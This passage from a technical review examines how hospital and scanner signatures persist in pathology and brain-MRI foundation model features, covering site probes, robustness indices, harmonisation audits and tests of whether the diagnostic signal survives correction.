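GLMP replaces the image with a written description. Zhang and colleagues divide a slide into small squares and use a foundation model to sort them into ten groups of similar tissue. They send 25 squares from each group to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, which describes each group under five headings: architecture, cells and their grade, boundaries between structures, supporting tissue and inflammation, and necrosis or other key features. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers. The features of square *i* are then

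*z*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>ij</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub>

where *s*<sub>j</sub> is the list for group *j*, averaged over ten descriptions, and *p*<sub>ij</sub> measures how closely the square resembles that group.

The researchers instructed Gemini to describe biology and leave out technical artefacts, which made the hospital much harder to recognise. On lymph node slides from two hospitals, a linear probe identified the hospital from GLMP's features with 62% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% for the pathology foundation models and 50% by guessing. When the researchers also asked for a description of the staining and the scanner's effects, accuracy rose to 73%.

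GLMP has an important advantage over gradient reversal and image translation because it doesn't try to make the hospitals' feature distributions match. If one hospital sees more high-grade tumours, the descriptions can reflect this, and the difference stays in the features. Some of the probe's remaining accuracy may therefore come from differences between the patients.

However, the features can contain only what the descriptions mention. Gemini is instructed to write one or two sentences under each heading and to omit "minor, focal, or incidental findings". A small cluster of cancer cells in a lymph node is a focal finding, but it may be the most important thing on the slide. If those cells fall into a group of mostly normal tissue, the description may leave them out.

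The test scores are consistent with some loss of detail. When the team trained on lymph node slides from one hospital and tested on slides from the other, GLMP's AUC was 0.971, while the seven pathology foundation models scored between 0.980 and 0.993. When training and testing both used lung slides from a mix of hospitals, GLMP scored 0.882, behind six of the seven. It came first when the lung test slides came from a new hospital, with 0.891 against 0.881 for the next best model, but it lost that lead when the team grouped the squares with a different algorithm, which lowered its score to 0.861. When the team deliberately linked hospital to disease in the lung training slides and reversed the link for testing, every model got worse, but only GLMP stayed above an AUC of 0.5.

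Results also depend heavily on the language model. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy on the lymph node task fell from 91% to 74%. The researchers judged the descriptions by how well the resulting features performed and did not directly assess whether the descriptions were clinically accurate. Because the descriptions are written in words rather than numbers, a pathologist could check them against the slides for findings that Gemini had missed or invented.

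## Measuring how much hospital information remains

A site probe gives firmer evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. If it identifies the site of new patients better than chance, the features must contain site information. If it doesn't, the information may be gone, or the probe may have been too simple, poorly trained or trained on the wrong images.

The formula for the ideal hospital classifier in gradient reversal leads to the same conclusion. No probe can have a lower expected loss than *H*(*S*) − *I*(*Z*; *S*), so a probe with an expected loss of *L*<sub>H</sub> on new patients shows that

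*I*(*Z*; *S*) ≥ *H*(*S*) − *L*<sub>H</sub>

With equal numbers of images from two hospitals, *H*(*S*) is 1 bit. A loss of 0.3 bits means the features contain at least 0.7 bits of information about the hospital. A loss of 1 bit, the same as guessing, only means they contain at least zero bits, which is true of any features.

In studies of harmonised images, researchers often train a probe on the original images and apply it unchanged to the harmonised ones. If this *frozen probe* becomes less accurate, they conclude that harmonisation removed the site effect. But the probe may fail just because the harmonised images differ from the ones it was trained on. Researchers can instead train a new probe on the harmonised images.

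### An audit on the ABIDE brain scans

In *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, Islam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on ABIDE I, an autism research dataset of 1,112 brain scans from 17 sites. They took one slice from each scan and applied seven harmonisation methods, most of which aimed to make the slices look like those from New York University (NYU), the largest site. They ran some methods twice, which gave ten sets of harmonised images. The test set had 90 people from the other 16 sites. Scores are balanced accuracies, averaged over those sites, so guessing gives about 0.06.

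The researchers' first frozen probe scored 0.95 on the original slices, which would normally be high enough to use it for measuring the remaining hospital information. They then repeated its training with different random seeds, and also trained five probes for four times as long. None of these probes were trained on harmonised images.

| Test images | First frozen probe | Same training, five seeds | Longer training, five seeds |
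|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.81–0.98 | 1.00 |
| Histogram matching | 0.44 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.55–0.68 |
| CycleGAN | 0.31 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.44–0.54 |
| StarGAN, aggressive setting | 0.21 | 0.18–0.54 | 0.65–0.81 |
| HACA3 | 0.25 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Blurred originals | 0.07 | – | – |

Like CycleGAN, StarGAN and HACA3 are image-translation networks, while histogram matching adjusts an image's brightness values to match a reference distribution. On the same CycleGAN images, the probe scored 0.13 with one seed and 0.59 with another. The first score would suggest that CycleGAN had nearly removed the site effect, and the second that much of it remained. Checking the probes on the original images wouldn't have revealed this disagreement, since one that scored 0.98 there scored 0.20 on the CycleGAN images.

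The blurred slices were a control. Blurring doesn't harmonise images, and it moved their brightness values further from NYU's, but it still lowered the frozen probe's accuracy to chance. The probe assigned almost every blurred slice to Yale, and assigning every slice to the same one of 16 sites gives a balanced accuracy of 1/16, or about 0.06.

Probes scored much higher when they were trained on the harmonised slices instead of the originals. On images from histogram matching, CycleGAN and a diffusion model, scores rose from 0.33–0.45 to 0.87–0.91. For HACA3, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Longer training on the original images had made little difference for HACA3, so a developer who only improved the probe trained on those images would still have missed the remaining site information.

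Much of that information was in the distribution of brightness levels. A probe identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.71 from only a histogram of each HACA3 image, which counts the pixels at each brightness level without recording where they are. Part of HACA3's effect on the frozen probe came from its preparation steps. Correcting uneven brightness and aligning the scans lowered that probe's score from 0.95 to 0.61 before the network changed the images.

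The outline of the head, with nothing inside it, gave a score of 0.73–0.86, compared with 0.22 for age, sex and diagnosis together. An outline can depend on who the patients are, how staff position them and the shape of the scanner's voxels, the small blocks that make up a 3D image. Harmonisation that corrects contrast should not change the outline, so a newly trained probe could still identify the site even if the contrast were corrected perfectly.

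Islam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the skull and scalp removed. For most methods, probes trained on the harmonised images still did clearly better than those trained on the originals. With HACA3, image probes did no better than brain shape alone, but brightness histograms still gave 0.48. Histograms reflect anatomy as well as the scanner, because a brain with larger fluid spaces has more dark pixels on this type of scan.

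The researchers recommend reporting four things:

- **Several well-trained probes.** The report should describe their training and give their accuracy on the original images, the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled site labels, and how closely the harmonised images resemble the originals.
- **Probes trained on the harmonised images.** These need controls for head shape and brightness. A high score means site information remains, but not necessarily that harmonisation failed.
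- **Movement towards the target site.** This should be separate from the amount of change. In the audit, the method whose images stayed closest to the originals moved them only a quarter as far towards NYU as CycleGAN did.
- **Uncertainty.** This covers both the people tested and repeated outputs from the same generator. Two outputs from the diffusion model differed more from each other than from the original scan.

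The audit is a poor guide to which harmonisation method is best, because it used one slice per person and between 2 and 15 test subjects per site, and the researchers wrote their own untuned versions of every method except HACA3. These weaknesses matter less for its main point, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a low frozen-probe score doesn't prove the site information has gone.

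### Site information in untrained networks

A high probe score is often taken as a finding about what a foundation model learned during pretraining. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested that interpretation on brain scans from ABIDE-I and from a second collection, ABIDE-II, using six sites from each with no overlap between them. The study compared three versions of one network: one pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, one pretrained on CT scans, and one whose weights were still random. The site score corrects balanced accuracy for guessing,

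*d* = max( 0, (balanced accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*) )

where *K* is the number of sites. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Network | Site score, ABIDE-I | Site score, ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain MRI | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained on CT | 0.926 | 0.79 |
| Untrained | 0.956 | 0.88 |

Untrained networks of two other designs also scored above 0.9 on average on ABIDE-I. Rahbar then dropped the network, shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, and gave the 1,728 brightness values directly to a linear classifier, which predicted the site with a score of 0.95. The same values predicted sex with a score of only 0.33 and explained 7% of the variation in age.

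Site information in these features therefore comes from the scans, and the networks preserve it whether or not they have been trained. Random weights scramble an image but don't necessarily discard simple differences in brightness or framing, which a linear classifier can detect. Cleaner pretraining data alone is thus unlikely to produce features without site information. Rahbar concludes that developers have to remove it deliberately, and recommends reporting results from the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and on the raw image.

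The shrunken scans also help explain the blur result in the other audit. Reducing a scan to 1,728 values removes far more detail than a mild blur does, yet the site remained easy to identify. The blurred slices probably still contained plenty of site information that the frozen probe hadn't been trained to use. This is an inference, because Islam and colleagues didn't train a new probe on the blurred slices.

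The site information in the scans doesn't necessarily come from the scanners. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis left 95% to 99.8% of the site score, so these recorded differences between patients explain little of it. Other differences, such as how much people moved during the scan, could still contribute, and ABIDE has no repeat scans of the same people at different sites. The images also kept the skull and were not aligned to a common template, so even a very small version of an image would show roughly how the site framed the head.

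### The robustness index

A probe measures whether hospital information is present, but not how prominent it is. Features can reveal the hospital and still be organised mainly by disease. PathoROB, the pathology benchmark that Kömen and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, measures the balance between hospital and disease information with a *robustness index*.

The calculation starts with one image patch and finds the *k* patches with the most similar features, leaving out any from the same slide. Some of these neighbours share both the class and the hospital of the original patch, and others share neither. The index ignores both groups, because their similarity could come from either cause. It counts only neighbours with the same class from another hospital (SO) and neighbours with another class from the same hospital (OS). Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026),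 in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, write it as

RI = Σ<sub>i</sub> SO<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> (SO<sub>i</sub> + OS<sub>i</sub>)

with the sums over all patches *i*. An index of 1 means that disease always wins this contest and 0 means that the hospital does. Suppose three patches each have ten neighbours:

| Patch | Same class, same hospital | Same class, other hospital (SO) | Other class, same hospital (OS) | Other class, other hospital |
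|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal, hospital B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SO counts and the OS counts each add up to 4, so the index is 4/8 = 0.5. A majority vote among the neighbours would classify all three patches correctly. The third patch has no effect on the index, although all its neighbours come from its own hospital.

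The result also depends on the number of neighbours, *k*. PathoROB finds the *k* that best predicts the biological class for each model, then uses the median of those values for every model.

The benchmark has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. According to BIFOLD, they form four balanced datasets drawn from three public sources: lymph nodes from the Camelyon collections, several cancers from TCGA, and oesophageal tissue. The team tested 20 foundation models and found robustness problems in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) gives the preprint's range of scores as 0.463 to 0.877 and reports a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of pretraining data. Models trained on both images and text reports also did well.

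A single average hides large differences between datasets. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* gives these scores for models before fine-tuning:

| Model | TCGA | Camelyon | Oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.737 | 0.382 | 0.746 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 |
| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 |

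Phikon-v2's index on Camelyon is close to zero, but Grisi and colleagues found that a vote among nearest neighbours in its feature space still separated tumour from normal tissue with 95% balanced accuracy. Both results can hold because most neighbours share both the class and the hospital of the image being classified, so they help the vote but don't count towards the index.

The scanner seems to account for much of the hospital signature in the same Camelyon features. Three of the five Dutch hospitals used the same make of scanner, and their patches form a single cluster in Phikon-v2's features. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and each forms its own cluster, although they may also differ in other ways.

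### What the index adds to a probe

On Camelyon, only 10–46% of the patches had any neighbours that counted towards the index, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues point out that the index therefore compares models on different patches. With *k* set to 11, most neighbourhoods were too small, because the first neighbour that counted was typically about the 149th nearest.

They also found that the index ranked the models almost exactly as a site probe would. The more accurately a model's nearest neighbours identified the hospital, the lower its index, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The index was still useful for predicting how much accuracy models lost when the researchers linked hospital to disease in the training data. Models with a higher index lost less accuracy on hospitals represented in training, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.92 across the three datasets.

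Their alternative, CRoMa, gives every patch its own score,

( *d*<sub>OS</sub> − *d*<sub>SO</sub> ) / ( *d*<sub>OS</sub> + *d*<sub>SO</sub> )

where *d*<sub>SO</sub> is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals, and *d*<sub>OS</sub> is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. The score is negative when the wrong-class patches are closer. On Camelyon, the share of patches with a score of zero or below ranged from 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L. A good average can therefore hide a sizeable group of patches for which the hospital matters more than the disease.

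The comparison included DINOv2-B, a network pretrained on everyday photographs. It had a higher index (0.561) than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the worst at recognising tumours. Pathology pretraining may therefore make hospital information more prominent in the features, even if that information was already in the images, as it was in Rahbar's brain scans.

A middling index can also come from weak features. If the neighbours were random and every combination of class and hospital were equally common, the expected index with *C* classes and *H* hospitals would be

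( *H* − 1 ) / ( *H* + *C* − 2 )

That value is 0.5 for two classes and two hospitals, but 0.8 for two classes and five hospitals, so scores from datasets with different numbers of classes or hospitals are hard to compare. One of PathoROB's TCGA datasets avoids this problem by comparing two classes and two centres at a time, in 94 combinations.

The index began as a simpler ratio. In their 2025 study of ten models, de Jong and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Neighbours that shared both were included in both counts, which pulled the ratio towards 1. In the three-patch example, the old ratio would be 24/24 = 1, equivalent to 0.5 on the new scale. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, on data where the ratio could range from roughly 0.25 to 4.

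### Diagnostic errors and attempted repairs

In one case that BIFOLD describes, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

De Jong and colleagues examined such errors in a nearest-neighbour classifier. When it chose the wrong cancer type for a patch, they checked which centres the neighbours labelled with that type came from. For the cancer types they examined, about 20% of these neighbours would be expected to share the misclassified patch's centre if centre made no difference. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

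An earlier study, *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024), linked hospital to disease in the training data for nine pathology models and reversed the link in the test data. Accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training data to between 20% and 50%, or lower, when the link was complete. Newer models such as UNI and Virchow lost slightly less accuracy when the link was partial, even though linear probes generally found stronger hospital signatures in them. This is further evidence that the presence of hospital information doesn't determine how much a classifier relies on it.

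The same study tried Reinhard and Macenko stain normalisation. Both improved tumour classification when hospital and disease were linked, but accuracy stayed below chance when the link was complete. For most models, a linear probe could still identify the hospital after normalisation, with over 80% accuracy among five lung cancer sites and over 97% between two lymph node sites. Normalisation affected classifiers that rely on distances between features more, which suggests that it removes the most prominent part of the hospital signature and leaves the subtler parts.

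For PathoROB, Kömen and colleagues also corrected the features. This considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors without retraining the foundation models. But Ebbert and Della Corte note that even stain normalisation and batch correction together didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy across hospitals.

ComBat was less successful in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026), which tested whole-slide diagnosis with six foundation models, four diagnostic tasks and two methods of combining patches into a prediction for the slide. Each task had slides from two hospitals. The study varied the link between hospital and diagnosis from none to complete in the training slides, with no link in the test slides. ComBat lowered balanced accuracy, averaged over this range, in 34 of the 48 combinations of model, task and method. The mean change was only −0.63 points,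 but individual changes ranged from −8.48 on a breast cancer task to +7.84 on a lymph node task.

Carretero and colleagues suggest that ComBat may have removed information needed for the diagnosis. This is plausible, especially where each hospital supplied only one diagnosis, because hospital and disease effects can't be separated in such training slides. The averages don't show how strong the link between hospital and diagnosis was when the losses occurred.

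### Damaged features and different patients

Neither probe scores nor the robustness index can establish whether a correction preserved the diagnostic signal. Hospital information can disappear because the correction damaged the features, and it can remain because patients differ between hospitals.

Rahbar repeatedly trained a linear classifier to identify the site and removed the feature directions it had used. At the network's last stage, this lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.066. A separate decoder network used features from all five stages to outline brain structures. Removing the site directions at the last stage alone did not harm these outlines, but removing them at all five stages cut their overlap with the reference outlines from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. For the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, the overlap fell from 0.832 to 0.004.

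Removing the same number of random directions left the average overlap at 0.83, so the loss didn't come simply from having fewer dimensions. Rahbar concludes that the directions carrying site information also carry anatomy. The experiment may overstate how much anatomy was permanently lost, because the decoder was trained on unaltered features and retraining it might have recovered some accuracy. Random directions may also contain less of the variation in the features, in which case removing them would be expected to do less damage. Still, a developer who checked only the site score would have concluded that the removal had worked.

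The robustness index can miss the loss of information about differences within a class. Suppose an encoder produced 1 for every tumour and 0 for all normal tissue. No patch would have neighbours of the wrong class, so the index would be a perfect 1. The encoder would also detect every tumour, but its features couldn't distinguish tumours by grade, subtype or the patient's outlook.

This matters more as developers begin to optimise the index directly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes SPECTRA, a method that fine-tunes pathology models to give matching features to the same tissue on different scanners and with different stains. It raised the average index of all seven models it was applied to, from 0.470–0.861 to 0.836–0.909. The researchers also used the index to choose when to stop training, so the final index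 values aren't an independent test. On the TCGA data, the share of neighbours with the correct class fell for every model, by 0.010 to 0.030. Average scores for predicting gene activity and classifying slides improved, but the index did not reflect this small loss in correct neighbours.

Differences between patients can make the scores look bad even when the features are good. In the earlier example with disease rates of 10% and 50%, perfect diagnostic features let a probe identify the hospital 70% of the time. PathoROB balances its classes across hospitals, which removes the effect of prevalence but not differences within a class. If one hospital's tumours are more advanced, they may have few close matches at other hospitals, which would lower the index even if all the hospitals used identical equipment.

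Ebbert and Della Corte's tests show that features can carry a strong signature and still be comparatively good for diagnosis. They used nine prostate slides, all from one hospital, and measured how well features identified the slide instead of the hospital. Of the seven models tested, HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, identified the slide most accurately, at 90.3% against 81.0% for Virchow2. It was also the best at grading tissue on a slide left out of training, with 59.7% accuracy against 47.2% for Virchow2. Choosing Virchow2 over HistoEncoder for its weaker signature would therefore have meant less accurate grading, although nine slides are too few to rank the models reliably.

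## Testing whether the diagnostic signal survived

Yang and colleagues give several reasons why researchers have not yet verified that MRI harmonisation preserves biological information, even though current methods can make data from different sites look alike. One is that nobody knows what a perfectly harmonised scan would look like, so researchers have no reference to compare their results with. When hospitals see different patients, the data may also not be enough to separate the scanner's effect from the disease's. Better test scores don't show that the biological information was preserved, because a classifier can improve on one task while the features lose information that other tasks need.

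Yang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of test. The most informative tests compare images of the same patient or tissue, so that differences between the images come from the equipment.

### The same people on several scanners

In a *travelling-subject study*, the same volunteers visit several sites within a short time. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, sent nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 to 12 sites, for a total of 411 scanning sessions. They combined these scans with a collection of 805 patients and healthy people from nine of the sites, and modelled the strength of each connection between brain regions as

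average + scanner effect + case-mix effect + disorder effect + individual effect + noise

Every site scanned the same nine travellers, all men, so differences between sites in their scans show the scanner effect. After accounting for that effect, any remaining difference between sites, for example among healthy people, comes from whom each site recruited. The table gives the standard deviation of each effect across 35,778 connections.

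| Source of the difference | Size |
|---|---|
| Individual travellers | 0.066 |
| Scanner | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Case mix, healthy people | 0.027 |
| Case mix, patients with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Case mix, patients with depression | 0.021 |

The case-mix effects were more than half as large as the disorder effects, so a method that removed every difference between sites would also remove a lot of biological variation.

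The researchers then subtracted only the scanner effect. In data they had held back, this reduced the scanner effect by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat, and raised the ratio of disorder effect to scanner effect by 39%. A 29% smaller scanner effect would by itself raise the ratio by 41% (1/0.71 − 1), so the increase isn't evidence that the signs of disease became stronger. The method could hardly have changed the disorder effect, because it subtracts the same numbers from everyone scanned at a site. The comparison also favoured the method, because scans of the same nine men were in both halves of the data.

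A study of children with ADHD shows why agreement between scanners isn't enough. Shou, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, scanned 14 healthy adults on four scanners and used them to correct the scans of 294 children, 116 of whom had ADHD. Among the travellers, the travelling-subject method and ComBat did equally well. Both raised the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from differences between people, from 0.60 to 0.68. Among the children, they had different effects:

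| Correction | Scanner effect | Case-mix effect, children without ADHD | Case-mix effect, children with ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Travelling-subject | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| ComBat | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

ComBat removed 45% of the scanner effect but also about a third of the case-mix effect, even though the researchers had given it the children's age, sex, handedness and diagnosis. Some of that third may have been scanner effect. Two of the three sites had only one scanner each, so it is hard to separate the effects of a site's scanner from those of its patients in the children's data.

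After the travelling-subject correction, ten brain regions were significantly smaller in children with ADHD, compared with three after ComBat or no correction. The additional regions may reflect differences in age and sex rather than surviving disease signal, because the children with ADHD were on average more than two years younger than the others, and far more of them were boys. When Shou and colleagues matched the groups on age, sex and handedness, only one region remained significant after either correction. However, the matched groups were smaller, which also makes differences harder to detect.

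### What healthy travellers can't show

Roffet, Delrieux and Patow (2022) point out in *Assessing Multi-Site rs-fMRI-Based Connectomic Harmonization Using Information Theory* that the main practical obstacle to these studies is that the same people have to travel to every site. The seven public datasets that Yang and colleagues list contain only 64 travellers in total, and none of the reported ages is above 55, which makes them a poor match for dementia, a condition that mostly affects older people. *Harmonising Multisite Brain MRI Data* describes a British study that scanned healthy elderly volunteers on eight scanners. It compares how much a measurement varies between scans of one person with how much it varies between people. The variation between people matters because a correction that gave everyone the same value would make the scanners agree perfectly but erase any difference between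 patients and healthy people.

Scans of healthy volunteers can't show whether signs of disease survive harmonization. *Harmonization of diffusion MRI on healthy subjects using NeuroCombat and LongCombat* acknowledges this limitation, as its travelling subjects were healthy adults of similar age. A scanner may also change how a lesion looks in ways that scans of healthy tissue don't reveal.

Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, scanned 14 people, nine of whom had stable multiple sclerosis, at Johns Hopkins, then at three to five other American sites, and then at Johns Hopkins again, all within three months. The team used an improved version of the image-translation network HACA3 to make the other sites' scans look like the first Johns Hopkins scan, and measured how closely they matched. They also tested the method on one healthy man who had been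 scanned on 116 machines.

One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends on the squared difference between two images averaged over the whole image, so it detects lost lesions poorly. Suppose a lesion fills 0.01% of the image and differs from its surroundings by 30% of the brightness range. If the ratio would otherwise be 28 decibels, erasing the lesion lowers it by only about 0.02 decibels. A more direct test would count how many lesions in the reference scan are still visible in the harmonised one.

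### The same tissue, rescanned

A tissue slide can be scanned on several machines more easily than a patient can. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 small regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines, which researchers can use to test whether a correction makes the features of the same tissue more alike. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) reduced the distance between scanners' features by 16.3–38.5% on this dataset. A smaller distance doesn't show that the diagnostic signal survived, because features that lost all their detail would also move closer together.

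A more useful test compares diagnoses across scanners. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the cancer grades that three models assigned to the same prostate slides when scanned on three machines. Average agreement between scanners ranged from 0.905 to 0.956, on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger disagreements count more heavily. Most disagreements were by one grade. A model can still give the same wrong grade on every scanner, so the test also needs a correct grade for each slide.

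The evaluation should also measure sensitivity at a fixed threshold. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) notes that this sensitivity can change between scanners even when the AUC hardly does.

### Thirty laboratories and fourteen kinds of tumour

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, studied both staining and scanning in sarcomas (rare cancers of soft tissue and bone) and tumours that resemble them. They chose one patient for each of 14 diagnoses, cut neighbouring sections from each tumour, and sent each of 30 British hospital laboratories one section per tumour for routine staining. They scanned the returned slides on three machines and obtained 1,243 usable images.

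This is an excellent design for measuring the effect of staining, but the team used these images only to plot colours and features, and didn't report how often the models diagnosed them correctly. The features grouped mainly by diagnosis. But there was only one patient per diagnosis, so grouping by diagnosis is the same as grouping by patient, and the plots don't show that the features capture what patients with the same tumour have in common.

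The accuracy figures come from other slides. The researchers trained classifiers on slides from one hospital and tested them on 280 more slides from that hospital and on 813 slides from other patients, stained at many institutions. The table gives the average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses, with the standard deviation between diagnoses in brackets.

| Model | Slides from one hospital (%) | Slides from many institutions (%) |
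|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9 (6.3) | 84.2 (18.9) |
| TITAN | 93.2 (7.0) | 86.9 (8.6) |
| Virchow | 92.1 (6.7) | 85.9 (15.2) |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1 (6.6) | 73.7 (23.3) |
| Path Foundation | 91.1 (6.6) | 73.6 (15.7) |
| PRISM | 88.2 (9.3) | 81.1 (14.0) |
| ResNet50 | 82.1 (9.1) | 46.6 (30.6) |

The best three models lost 6 to 10 points. All these slides went through the same make of scanner, so the loss must come from the staining, other slide preparation or the patients. UNI-v2 and TITAN were less than three points apart on average, but UNI-v2's accuracy varied more than twice as much between diagnoses. The models did worst on nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma but remained accurate on three other diagnoses.

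Adding 121 slides from the outside institutions to the training set significantly improved four of the seven models, including on the two diagnoses with the worst results. This suggests that the features still contained much of the information needed, but that the classifiers hadn't learned to use it on unfamiliar slides.

The team studied scanners separately by training classifiers on eight cases per diagnosis, with the same slides scanned on each of the three machines. TITAN and UNI-v2 did about equally well whichever scanner supplied the training images. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 lost accuracy when the training and test scanners differed.

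### Simulated stains and 306 models

Restaining real tissue is slow, and it changes several things at once. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, changed the stain by computer instead. H&E stands for haematoxylin and eosin. As in Macenko normalisation, the darkness of each pixel in the three colour channels is roughly

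*i*<sub>H</sub> *s*<sub>H</sub> + *i*<sub>E</sub> *s*<sub>E</sub> + remainder

where *s* is the colour of each dye and *i* is its amount. The researchers rescaled the amounts or replaced the colours with values measured on real slides, and left the tissue's structure alone.

Researchers tested 306 models for detecting microsatellite instability on slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer. Microsatellite instability is a sign of faulty DNA repair that affects treatment. With the original stains, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.769 to 0.911.

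| Simulated stain | Median change in AUC | Largest fall in any model |
|---|---|---|
| Paler | −0.005 | −0.045 |
| Darker | +0.001 | −0.044 |
| Dyes less similar in colour | −0.001 | −0.032 |
| Dyes more similar in colour | −0.006 | −0.078 |

The typical model's performance hardly changed, but some models performed much worse. A high AUC on the original slides was only weakly associated with stability (the correlation between AUC and its variation was −0.28), so developers need to measure both. Ten models had an AUC above 0.90 that varied by less than 0.03.

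The study compared models, but the same protocol could test a correction. A good correction should make the AUC vary less between stains without lowering it on the original slides. The protocol does not cover section thickness, fixation or scanner sharpness. The AUC can also miss shifts in predicted probabilities, as Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge.

### Adding a disease effect of known size

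Researchers can also add a sign of disease to healthy people's images or features, apply the correction, and measure how much of the sign remains. They should make the sign more common at one hospital than the other, because many corrections preserve a sign that is equally common at both.

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 100 healthy patients, and B's scanner adds 5 units to a feature. Researchers then add 10 units to the feature in 20 patients at A and 80 at B. Before correction, altered patients average 13 units more than unaltered ones, which overestimates the added signal by 3 units because most altered patients were scanned at B. After the researchers subtract each hospital's average, the difference is 6.4 units, an underestimate. With 50 altered patients at each hospital, the correction would have given exactly 10.

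This test is limited because researchers choose what to add. An artificial disease effect may survive because it doesn't change the features that identify the hospital, whereas a real disease might. It is therefore worth trying several kinds of effect, including some in the directions a site probe relies on.

Yang and colleagues describe a version that uses real disease. Researchers first measure the effect of disease in data where the sites have similar patients. They then leave out selected patients so that disease is correlated with site, apply the correction, and check whether it recovers the original effect. They can also shuffle the diagnoses and repeat the whole analysis. If a model predicts the shuffled diagnoses better than chance, the procedure is creating a false signal.

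### Diagnosis within one hospital and at a new one

When no repeat images exist, developers can compare how well a model diagnoses patients within each hospital before and after the correction. Recognising the hospital can't help the model if every patient in the test attends the same one. The images may still contain clues to the ward or the type of machine, as they did at Mount Sinai.

This test needs a separate classifier trained at each hospital, to show whether the features still contain the diagnostic information, and a single classifier shared by all hospitals, to show whether the same feature values indicate disease everywhere. In the earlier mean-centring example, healthy and diseased patients had corrected values of −2 and 8 at hospital A, and −8 and 2 at hospital B. The AUC is perfect within each hospital, but a cut-off of 3, halfway between the two groups at A, misses every diseased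 patient at B. Developers should therefore also report each hospital's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the shared cut-off.

A leave-one-hospital-out test comes closer to real use, but its result combines two effects. If removing a shortcut raises the AUC at a new hospital by 0.05 and losing signs of disease lowers it by 0.03, the developer sees a gain of 0.02 and may not suspect any loss. The result also depends on which hospitals are available, and five hospitals give only five examples of what a new hospital might be like, however many patients each has.

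### Age, sex and gene activity as stand-ins for disease

According to Yang and colleagues, the most common check is whether features still show their known relationships with variables such as age, sex or diagnosis. Age and sex are popular because nearly every dataset records them. If a correction destroys the relationship between age and cortical thickness, it has probably removed other biological signal too.

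Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Age and sex affect large parts of the brain, while an early tumour may occupy only a few voxels. The test is also partly circular when the correction uses the same variable. If age is a covariate, ComBat is designed to preserve the effect of age, so that effect may survive even if the effect of an unrecorded disease does not.

For pathology, gene activity measured in the same piece of tissue is a more demanding stand-in for diagnostic signal. In *Towards Trustworthy Biological Alignment in TabPFN-Probed Pathology Foundation Models*, Bhattacharjee, Das and colleagues (2026) predicted the activity of groups of related genes from the features of 240 breast, skin and brain samples. With the foundation model UNI, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.303 with the measurements, about 19 times the correlation after shuffling.

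They also shuffled the measurements among patches within each tissue section. A model that has learned only which section a patch comes from would score as well as before, but one that links local tissue to local gene activity would do worse. This control matters because a linear classifier could identify the section at up to 214 times the chance rate. The study didn't test any method for removing hospital information, but developers could run the same checks before and after a correction.

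### Plotting what is lost against what is removed

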